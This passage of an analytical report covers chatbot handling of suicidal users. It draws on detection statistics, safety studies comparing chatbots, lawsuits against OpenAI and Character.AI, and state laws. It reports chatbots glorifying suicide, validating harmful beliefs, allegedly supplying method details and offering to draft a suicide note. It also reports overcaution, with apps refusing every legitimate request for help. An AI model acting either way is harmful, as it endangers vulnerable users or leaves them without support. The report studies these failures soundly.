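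Zero tolerance for misses makes M infinite, so the threshold falls to zero. No user's probability of danger is exactly zero, so the company would have to flag everyone, including people asking for recipes. Even a finite M can lead to this result. If 0.15% of users are at risk and a miss is more than about 670 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule calls for intervening with the average user before reading any of the conversation. Under zero tolerance for deaths, both errors would be infinitely bad, because an unwanted intervention might also lead to a death, and the rule couldn't determine whether to intervene.

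### Eight million false alarms

Suppose that a chatbot has 800 million weekly users and that 0.15% of them are at risk, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company's detection system has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the users at risk. Its specificity is 99%, meaning that it correctly leaves 99% of the other users alone. These accuracy figures are invented, and the results for one week would be:

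| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,140,000 | 7,988,000 | 9,128,000 |
| **Not flagged** | 60,000 | 790,812,000 | 790,872,000 |
| **Total** | 1,200,000 | 798,800,000 | 800,000,000 |

Only about one flagged user in eight is at risk. The system raises about 8 million false alarms and still misses 60,000 people who are at risk. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

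Intervening with every flagged user is worthwhile if missing someone at risk is more than seven times as bad as a false alarm. That is surely the case for showing a hotline number, but it may not be for sending the police. Reaching the 60,000 people at risk who were not flagged would mean intervening with all 791 million unflagged users, or about 13,000 for each one at risk.

The company could also make its system more selective. If specificity rose to 99.9% and sensitivity fell to 80%, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms and 240,000 misses. The change would avoid about 40 false alarms for each additional miss. Given the harms assumed earlier for each kind of error, the company should use the more selective setting for alerting relatives and the original one for showing a hotline number.

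Human reviewers could remove many false alarms before anyone received an alert. But checking 9.1 million flags a week, at one minute each, would take about 3,800 full-time reviewers.

### How current chatbots respond

In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. It estimated that after the update, replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its guidelines 65% less often, and replies in other sensitive areas 65% to 80% less often. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91%.

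The 65% reduction is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not give the rate of bad replies in real use before or after the update. If each of 1.2 million at-risk users received one relevant reply a week, a fall from 10% to 3.5% would still leave 42,000 of them with a bad reply each week, while a fall from 0.1% to 0.035% would leave only 420. OpenAI also wrote the guidelines itself, and clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

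Companion chatbots seem to do much worse. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared them with general-purpose chatbots in 960 simulated conversations. The researchers work for Singapore's media and technology regulator and FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. An AI model played six kinds of user, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who either had suicidal thoughts or were planning suicide. Another model, GPT-5.4, counted harmful behaviours such as validating harmful beliefs, glorifying suicide or displacing human relationships.

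| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best-friend character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

All of these chatbots would fail a rule that prohibited every behaviour on the list. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed at least one of the behaviours in nearly half their conversations. Such a rule would treat Claude and Character.AI alike, although their records are very different. A narrower rule might prohibit only glorifying suicide, moving a user closer to it, or providing dangerous instructions. The companion apps did at least one of these in 71% of conversations with users who were planning suicide.

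Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations but often responded harmfully. The companion apps often replied sympathetically, but their rate of crisis referrals was 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots.

The exact percentages call for some caution because the six experts who reviewed the definitions of the behaviours did not check how GPT-5.4 applied them. GPT-5.4 might also rate GPT-5.5 too favourably because the same company made both, though Claude Sonnet 5, from a different company, scored even better.

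### After the user declines help

A referral achieves little if the user ignores it. Nepal and colleagues note that most people who see a hotline number while searching online about suicide don't call it, and that people with worse symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. In their September 2026 test, all 17 chatbots recommended outside help, nearly always in their first reply. The simulated user then declined up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten.

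Neither continuing to repeat a referral nor stopping is clearly better. The four Claude models kept asking whether the user was safe. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referral, but it asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject. But chatbots that stopped referring users sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

Only 2% of the replies that urged users to seek help asked what was stopping them. Asking seems an obvious improvement, because a user who fears the police needs different advice from one who can't afford a therapist. Suicide prevention courses for the public teach people to address such barriers, but nobody has tested whether this works when a chatbot does it.

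### The same models in apps and through APIs

Nepal and colleagues tested the chatbots through application programming interfaces (APIs), which developers use to build AI models into their own products. The companies' own apps often have extra safeguards. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models each of McBain's 30 questions 100 times through APIs and 100 times through the apps, collecting 30,000 replies. The models answered the most dangerous questions directly 24.8% of the time through APIs and 4.6% of the time in the apps. A game or homework tutor that a developer builds on one of these models may therefore respond less cautiously than the company's own app.

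The apps' safeguards can also block useful replies. When a user reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok answered directly in all 100 attempts through its API but in none of 100 attempts in its app. Cantor and colleagues warn that refusing to engage can cause harm by leaving someone without resources.

### Whether tests predict real conversations

Researchers disagree about how well these tests predict what happens to real users. The audit of Ash concluded that tests can misjudge a chatbot's performance in real use. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) argues that single-question tests miss harm that builds up gradually. In the paper's 810 simulated conversations, nine chatbots behaved more worryingly as the conversations went on, especially with users who showed signs of psychosis or mania. Newer models generally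 did better than older ones, except for Grok.

A problem with longer simulations is that the simulated users may be unrealistic. Clinicians gave the exchanges in that study an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism. But the model playing the user had instructions to provoke unsafe replies, so the results are better evidence of how chatbots can fail than of how often they do. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found that clinicians had mixed views on the realism of simulated users in VERA-MH, a test developed by the mental health company Spring Health.

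Tests also contain judgements about how harmful each kind of error is. VERA-MH rates the potential for harm as high when a chatbot fails to notice possible suicide risk and low when it raises a false alarm. That is reasonable when a false alarm means an unnecessary question about safety. But if a company trained its chatbot to score well on this test and then used the same threshold to alert parents, it would alert far too many.

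### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI's parental controls can alert a parent when a teenager's conversations show signs of acute distress. In August 2026 the company began introducing ChatGPT for Teens, a more cautious version for users aged 13 to 17, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI automatically applies this version to users it knows or suspects are teenagers. Errors in predicting age can give some teenagers the adult version and restrict some adults.

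Teenagers get the cautious version even if their parents do nothing, but alerts work only if a parent creates an account and links it to the teenager's. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* says parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

Common Sense Media, an American child safety group, tested the teen version of ChatGPT and rated it an unacceptable risk. OpenAI disputes the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The 450 prompts triggered only two alerts, but not every prompt necessarily called for one. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* also explains that some of the test accounts had no link to a parent.

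OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adult users name one adult for ChatGPT to alert about a serious risk of self-harm. The contact must accept the role. If the system detects such a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If the staff agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message that does not include the conversation.

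Few users may know about this feature. A producer who set up a new account for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) saw no mention of it, and when she asked, ChatGPT at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no figures. The feature is also least likely to reach people like Sophie Rottenberg, who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her family. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so they may not want to name anyone. Offering the feature to everyone at sign-up, before any crisis, would probably work better than relying on users to find it in their settings.

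### The police and the privacy objection

OpenAI is more willing to involve the police when a user threatens someone else than when users might hurt themselves. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes its 2025 policy, which was to steer users who might hurt themselves towards help and send plans to hurt others to human reviewers, who could contact the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that in April 2026 Altman apologised to the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge because OpenAI had banned an account but had not told the police about it before an attack there. OpenAI later said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but did not break the number down, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

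Chatbot companies that involved the police in suicide cases would do so on a very different scale from crisis hotlines. About 0.8% of calls to American crisis hotlines have led to an involuntary rescue. If OpenAI matched that rate among the 1.2 million users in the example, it would send emergency services to about 9,600 people a week against their wishes.

The privacy objection applies even when an alert is correct, because a company has to monitor everyone's conversations to find the few that are dangerous. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. OpenAI says the summaries improved safe responses in difficult suicide and self-harm tests by 39%. But they also let a private remark affect how ChatGPT treats a user later, and some summaries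 presumably contain errors, since their average accuracy score was 4.34 out of 5. Governments can also ask for what users write, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 such requests in the first half of 2026.

Monitoring can also make detection worse if users hide their suicidal thoughts because of it. In the example, the system missed 60,000 of the 1.2 million users at risk. If fear of an alert led one in ten of the 1.2 million to stop mentioning suicide, the system would miss another 114,000.

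## The lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI

Chatbot companies choose their own safeguards, but a jury can later find those safeguards inadequate. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over its safeguards in a San Francisco court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. The suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

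### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that the chatbot became his closest confidant within months, drew him away from his family, gave him detailed information about suicide methods, and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation or alerted his parents.

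The Raines mainly blame OpenAI's design choices. They say OpenAI originally told ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. They say it later told ChatGPT to let users feel heard and never quit the conversation, though still not to encourage self-harm. One passage of the complaint dates the end of the refusal rule to May 2024, before Adam was a regular user, and another to February 2025, two months before he died. The later date would help the family's case more because they say his use rose sharply after that, though worsening distress could also explain the rise.

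OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also says he told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people who ignored him, and that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years. The company's filing lists "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to act.

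OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the family quoted the conversations selectively. The full transcripts may well contain both the referrals and the harmful replies. Many good replies would not excuse one that helped a teenager plan his death, but they could affect a jury's view of what he would have done without the chatbot.

The case has not reached a verdict. It became part of a larger California proceeding in February 2026. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

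### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, along with Google, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with one of the app's characters. She alleged that the conversations were sexually explicit and that the character seemed to encourage his suicidal thoughts.

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. It compared the case to a suit in which parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. A California appeals court rejected that suit in 1988. The comparison is weak because a chatbot, unlike a song, responds to what each person tells it, which may include a wish to die.

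In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the claims for product liability, wrongful death and unjust enrichment go ahead. She was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. She also accepted that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

Garcia's case never reached a jury because she and several other families agreed in January 2026 to settle with Character.AI and Google on undisclosed terms. Techdirt argues that companies settle such cases to avoid headlines linking them to a suicide, so a settlement is weak evidence of fault. The settlement also leaves only an early ruling in the case, which other courts need not follow.

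### The coordinated cases and the state suits

The California cases are more likely to produce rulings that affect many families. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy combined 12 suits against OpenAI as proceeding No. 5431 and paused them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the move, and the Raines opposed it. The proceeding had grown to 33 cases by December 2026.

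The plaintiffs' motion covered eight of the original cases. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The others included claims by people who survived and say ChatGPT harmed their mental health.

Newer suits allege other kinds of harm. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several of the plaintiffs, helped sue over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. The suit alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that distorted his view of life. His family says he had no history of mental illness, so OpenAI could not easily argue, as it did with the Raines, that he was already at risk. But he could have been at risk without a known history. A rule prohibiting certain replies would also be hard to apply to this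 case, because a conversation about philosophy might contain none of them.

In another case, a man killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role. Such cases raise the same problem as robotaxis hitting pedestrians, since a person can die because of a product only someone else used.

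Nine states have also sued OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General did so in June 2026, naming Altman as a defendant. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Those eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

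### What each claim requires

Few of these claims fit either zero tolerance or net benefit exactly. The table shows what the plaintiff or the state must prove and whether OpenAI could cite benefits to other users as a defense. In the private suits, the plaintiff must also prove that the fault caused the harm.

| Claim | Main question | Do benefits to other users count? |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design, consumer expectations | Was the product less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect? | No |
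| Defective design, risk-benefit | Do the design's benefits outweigh its risks? | Yes, if a safer design would lose them |
| Negligence | Did the company take reasonable care? | Yes, in judging whether a precaution was reasonable |
| Failure to warn | Did the company disclose dangers it knew or could have known about? | Very little |
| Deceptive safety claims | Did the company mislead consumers? | No |

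California's Supreme Court set out the two design tests in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a construction loader that injured its operator. A plaintiff can win under either, and the Raines plead both.

Under the consumer-expectations test, the plaintiff must prove that the product was less safe in foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines argue that nobody would expect a chatbot to befriend a child and then help him plan his suicide. If a jury agrees, OpenAI cannot defend itself with evidence that the same design saves other people. The test is therefore close to the strict rule about behaviour, although it depends on what consumers expect rather than on a fixed list of prohibited replies.

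The risk-benefit test is closer to a net-benefit standard, but once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how likely and serious the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what consumers would have lost by it.

ChatGPT's help with homework would count for little in this comparison, because a safer version could give the same help. In the invented example from the start, 15 of every 100,000 users would die without a chatbot, 12 with the present one and 10 with a more careful version. OpenAI would have to justify the two extra deaths per 100,000 users compared with the more careful version. It could not win by showing that fewer users die with the present chatbot than with none. It could win if the more careful version caused more deaths than it prevented,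 for example by driving away people who had nobody else to talk to.

No study has shown whether a chatbot saves more lives by refusing to discuss suicide or by continuing to talk, so such a case could depend on who has the burden of proof. The company has it, and therefore loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. This gives OpenAI a good reason to run the trials of different safeguards that only a company of its size could afford.

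A judge also has to decide whether jurors may use the consumer-expectations test. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that the test suits only products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Jurors do not need an expert to know that a chatbot should not help a child plan a suicide. It is much harder to judge whether a chatbot should keep talking after someone mentions suicide, and a jury ought to consider that question under the risk-benefit test.

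Negligence concerns the company's conduct. Judges often explain it with a formula from a 1947 American case about a barge: a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The Raines say OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for its GPT-4o model into a week. They add that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers asked single questions but only 73.5% in longer conversations, a weakness that more realistic testing might have revealed before release.

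Four of the eight cases in the coordination motion also claim negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety law as evidence of negligence. California makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, whatever good the same person does elsewhere. This claim comes closest to a behaviour rule, but the word "deliberately" is a serious obstacle because a chatbot's reply does not by itself show that anyone at the company meant to encourage a suicide.

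A company can lose a failure-to-warn claim even if its design was the best available. The Raines say that a proper warning about emotional dependence and the limits of ChatGPT's safeguards would have led them to monitor or prevent Adam's use. According to the ABA Journal, OpenAI avoided liability in a radio host's defamation suit partly because it had warned users that the chatbot's output could be wrong. But a parent would not learn from a general notice about errors that a homework tool might discuss suicide.

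The state suits depend mostly on whether OpenAI's statements were true. States can usually seek penalties for deceiving consumers without proving that the deception caused a particular death, so they avoid the hardest part of the families' cases. But a company can reduce its risk of such penalties by promising less, without changing its chatbot.

### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

Families who sue usually have to show that the person would have lived but for the company's fault. California juries decide whether the fault was a "substantial factor" in the death, and it normally isn't one if the same death would have happened anyway. A jury therefore has to decide which of the four groups described earlier the user belonged to, which even a perfect randomized trial cannot determine.

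In a civil case, the jury only has to find that the product more likely than not caused the harm, meaning a probability above 50%. Where plaintiffs rely on statistics, some courts have required evidence that the product more than doubled the risk. A federal appeals court applied this rule under California law in 1995, when it rejected claims that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects.

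The reason for doubling is simple. If R is the risk with the product divided by the risk without it, the share of deaths that the product must have caused is at least:

(R − 1) ÷ R

This is half when R is 2. In the antidepressant trials in young people, R was 1.95 for suicidal thoughts or behaviour, which gives 49%, just short of the threshold.

The rule can undercompensate or overcompensate families. Suppose that 12 of every 100,000 at-risk users would die without a chatbot and 20 die with it. The chatbot caused at least 8 deaths, but that is only 40% of the 20, so no family could win on the statistics alone. If 30 died with it, the share would be 60%, and all 30 families could win even though the chatbot might have caused only 18 of the deaths.

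No such statistics exist for ChatGPT, so the families rely on transcripts. A detailed record of what someone planned before and after a reply could reasonably persuade a jury that the reply mattered. It could also mislead jurors, because they will read the worst messages already knowing the outcome.

A user's history of suicidal thoughts does not by itself defeat a claim. The eggshell-skull rule makes a defendant who injures an unusually fragile person responsible for the full injury. But OpenAI can use the history to argue that the person would have died anyway.

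Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's negligence and the death. In California, however, a defendant can be liable if their negligence caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse. Hospitals and jails can also be liable because they have a duty to protect people in their care.

The plaintiffs can argue that a suicide should not break the chain of causation when it is the danger the safeguards were supposed to prevent. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise suicidal users and estimates how many there are, so it cannot easily call such a death unforeseeable. The argument is stronger where a chatbot allegedly helped someone plan a suicide than where it only failed to talk them out of it. If jurors thought misuse of the chatbot had contributed to the death, they could reduce the damages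 without rejecting the claim.

### Paying for a death without banning the product

A company can owe money to people harmed by its product even if the product does more good than harm overall. A surgeon who has saved hundreds of patients must still pay if carelessness kills one, because the surviving patients cannot waive the dead patient's claim. Likewise, a family can show that a feature of ChatGPT wrongfully caused a death without showing that ChatGPT does more harm than good.

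These lawsuits are less strict than a zero-tolerance standard because the family has to prove a legal fault as well as a death, and a company that loses can pay and keep selling. If ChatGPT caused 72 deaths a year and prevented 720, and OpenAI paid $10 million for each death caused, it would pay $720 million a year, or 60 cents for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users.

The Raines want damages and an injunction, a court order that would require safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users. An injunction can affect people whose experiences the court has never examined, as it would if a judge ordered OpenAI to make ChatGPT end every conversation about suicide. Suppose this change led to one extra death a week for every 100,000 at-risk users. With 1.2 million such users, 624 more people would die each year. A judge should therefore want much better evidence about other users before ordering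 such a change than before awarding damages to one family.

### Whether liability makes chatbots safer

Damages could also change chatbots for all users. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, argue that a company facing liability for any conversation later linked to a death will protect itself by ending conversations or pushing the 988 hotline at every sign of distress. Either response could shame users, stop them from confiding, and leave them worse off. Miers and Yeh also fear that companies will invest less in detecting suicide risk. They suggest that lawmakers consider shielding chatbot companies from liability, much as federal law shields websites from liability for users' posts.

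California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1988. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, parents sued a church whose pastors had counselled their suicidal son. The court held that the pastors had no legal duty to refer him to a professional, partly because such a duty might deter people from seeking help. But the parents complained of a failure to act, while many of the chatbot suits allege active encouragement or assistance.

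The main problem Miers and Yeh identify is that a company pays for deaths it causes but gets nothing for deaths it prevents. Suppose a chatbot that keeps talking with users about suicide causes 10 deaths a year and prevents 40. If the company paid $10 million for each death the chatbot caused, ending all these conversations would save it $100 million a year, and 30 more people would die each year. The families of the 40 would have no harmful reply to show a jury, so they would be unlikely to sue.

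Economists who defend liability reply that making a company pay for harms gives it a reason to prevent those it could avoid cheaply. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would prevent 10 deaths a year without affecting anyone else. A company that had to pay $10 million for each death would save money by adding the safeguard, but with the liability shield that Miers and Yeh suggest, it might save money by leaving it out.

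This incentive is weaker when families don't sue. If only one in ten sued and won, the same safeguard would save the company only $10 million in damages, so the company would have no financial reason to spend $50 million on it. Punitive damages, which the Raines are seeking, can make up for some of the missing cases. Public counts probably miss many of the deaths that chatbots cause, so too little deterrence is as real a danger as too much.

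Companies' actions since the first suits support both sides. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts, and ChatGPT continued to discuss suicide. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in late 2025. Miers and Yeh predict this kind of withdrawal, although it may have been right for that product, given how badly its characters did in later tests. Public pressure and new laws were also pushing both companies to act, so the effect of the lawsuits alone is unclear.

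Courts could avoid much of the harm that Miers and Yeh describe by holding companies liable for replies that encourage or assist suicide, but not for merely letting the conversation continue. Besides alleging such assistance, the Raines' complaint treats the end of automatic refusals as a defect, though many suicide experts think refusals can do harm. A verdict based on the alleged assistance would give companies a reason to prevent such replies, but if it were based on the end of refusals, it would encourage companies to bring them back.

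### A no-fault fund

A fund can compensate injured people without a lawsuit. The US Congress created one for vaccine injuries in 1986, after lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven several manufacturers out of the market. A vaccine tax pays for it, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Families do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault or the vaccine defective, and the award for a death is $250,000. In return, the law largely protects manufacturers from lawsuits.

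The fund suits a net-benefit standard because it keeps a useful product available and compensates the few people the product harms. If chatbots caused 1,000 deaths a year and a similar fund paid $250,000 for each, an annual levy of about 21 cents on each of 1.2 billion users would cover the awards.

Deciding whom to pay would be much harder than it is for vaccines. The vaccine fund has a table of recognised injuries and presumes that the vaccine caused one if it appeared within a set time. Suicide is too common for timing alone to be good evidence that a chatbot caused it. Even if ChatGPT had no effect, 108,000 of its users would be expected to die by suicide each year. A fund that paid for every suicide within a week of a conversation could owe up to $27 billion a year for those deaths.

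A chatbot fund could instead pay only when the transcript contained replies such as encouragement of suicide shortly before the death. Families would not have to prove that the death would not have happened without the chatbot, which is nearly impossible to establish with confidence. The fund would still pay for some deaths that would have happened anyway and miss some that a chatbot caused, including some like the one the Habib family alleges. It would also need access to the conversations.

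Protecting chatbot companies from lawsuits in exchange for the levy would be riskier than protecting vaccine manufacturers. Regulators review a vaccine before anyone can sell it, but nobody has to approve a general-purpose chatbot, so lawsuits are one of the few outside pressures on its design. A levy that rose with each company's record of harmful replies would preserve some of that pressure.

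## Laws that ban AI therapy and laws that set conditions

A jury considers a chatbot's safeguards after someone has been hurt, but a legislature can set rules in advance that cover every user. In 2025, Illinois and Nevada banned AI therapy, and Utah allowed it with conditions. California and New York told companies how companion chatbots must respond to suicidal users.

### The bans in Illinois and Nevada

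Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* became law in August 2025. It prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public there, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or detect clients' emotions. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

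Illinois House Democrats (2025) quote Barbara Hernandez, a legislator who backed the bill, comparing therapy chatbots to people who pretend to have medical training and diagnose stomach pain. Her argument is about qualifications, and so is the law, so it doesn't fit either standard well. Under zero tolerance, a product is unacceptable because it causes harm, but Illinois bans a therapy chatbot even if it has never harmed anyone. A company also can't get the ban lifted by running a good trial, as it could under a precautionary rule that lasted only until the evidence was available. A clinician in Illinois could not offer clients even a closely supervised chatbot like Therabot.

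The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bans AI that a company has "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Companies also may not claim that their AI can provide such care, or knowingly cause it to call itself a therapist. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation. Character.AI's therapist character, which did very badly in Liao's tests, might break the rule against AI calling itself a therapist. But if a user created the character, Nevada would have to show that the company knowingly caused it to make that claim.

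Both states exempt self-help products that do not claim to offer therapy, so ChatGPT is probably outside both bans. People in Illinois can therefore discuss their depression with ChatGPT, while companies may not offer them a chatbot that psychologists designed for that purpose. Slingshot blocked Illinois users from Ash and asked them to write to their legislators. Anyone who switched to a general-purpose chatbot may have ended up with a worse one, since Ash did better in the same tests. Another company, Earkick, relabeled its "empathetic AI counselor" a "chatbot for self care", which does not by itself make the chatbot safer.

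The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that the ban could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. Nobody has shown that an unsupervised therapy chatbot is safe or effective, so the stronger objection is that Nevada gives companies no way to get permission by showing that theirs is. The same law requires the state to publish advice on using AI for support, so legislators expected people to keep doing so.

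### Utah's comparison with therapists

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) cover a generative chatbot if it talks with users much as a therapist would and the company says, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. The law excludes chatbots that only follow a script, so it would have covered Tessa only after Cass added generative AI. It is unclear whether the law covers ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not sell it as therapy but many users believe it helps them manage a condition.

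Utah requires companies to tell users that the chatbot is not human before they first use it, after any break of more than a week, and whenever they ask. Companies may not sell what users type or use it to choose advertisements. The state can fine them up to $2,500 per violation.

The law also gives companies a defence if the state accuses them of practising therapy without a licence. To use this defence, a company must have filed a safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy has to describe how the company tests the chatbot, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that it "poses no greater risk to a user" than therapy with a licensed professional.

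Utah's comparison with therapists resembles Britain's comparison of driverless cars with careful and competent drivers. It allows some harm, because therapy carries risks too, but it can be stricter than a net-benefit standard. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 people with a certain illness would die by suicide in a year with a therapist, 12 with a chatbot and 15 with no help. The chatbot would fail Utah's comparison even though it would save three lives per 100,000 among people who cannot get a therapist.

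In practice, the defence depends more on paperwork than on results. Utah requires companies to file their policies, but officials do not have to approve them or check the tests. The defence also applies only in licensing cases, so it would not protect a company from a lawsuit by a bereaved family.

### Suicide protocols in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) allows companies to run a companion chatbot only if they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

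*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) also requires a protocol with crisis referrals, but describes its purpose as "detecting and addressing" suicidal thoughts. That wording is better because a company could read California's wording as a reason to refuse to discuss suicide at all. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year, regardless of how many people use the chatbot.

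These are behaviour rules. They require one particular behaviour, the crisis referral, even though there is little evidence that referrals help.

The two states also differ on which chatbots they cover. California includes any chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT is probably covered, since people use it for much more than work. New York covers systems that simulate a human relationship, partly by asking unprompted questions about emotions. *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, which gives OpenAI a reasonable argument that ChatGPT is exempt. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies are trying to get some of their main products exempted from new state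 rules.

| Law | What it does | Maximum penalty | Does it cover general-purpose chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Bans AI therapy | $10,000 per violation | Probably not |
| Nevada | Bans AI built for therapy, and claims to provide it | $15,000 per violation | Only if the company claims they provide care |
| Utah | Requires disclosure and privacy | $2,500 per violation | Unclear |
| California, SB 243 | Requires a suicide protocol | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation | Probably |
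| New York, 2025 law | Requires a suicide protocol | $15,000 a day | Probably not |

### What the laws will reveal about their effects

From 1 July 2027, California will require companies to report how many crisis referrals their companion chatbots issued in the previous calendar year and to describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data.

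The number of referrals will be a poor measure of deaths prevented. It will not show how many different people saw a referral, whether they were at risk, whether they called, or what happened to them. It also depends heavily on how the company sets its detection system. In the earlier example with 800 million users, if each flag led to a referral, the more selective setting would cut weekly referrals by 81%, to about 1.8 million, but would reduce the number of at-risk users who saw one by only 16%.

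An earlier version of the bill would have provided more information. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, companies would have had to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot brought up suicide. The second figure would have helped show whether chatbots were breaking a behaviour rule. That version also required regular independent audits, according to the California State Assembly. The final law doesn't require either count or the audits.

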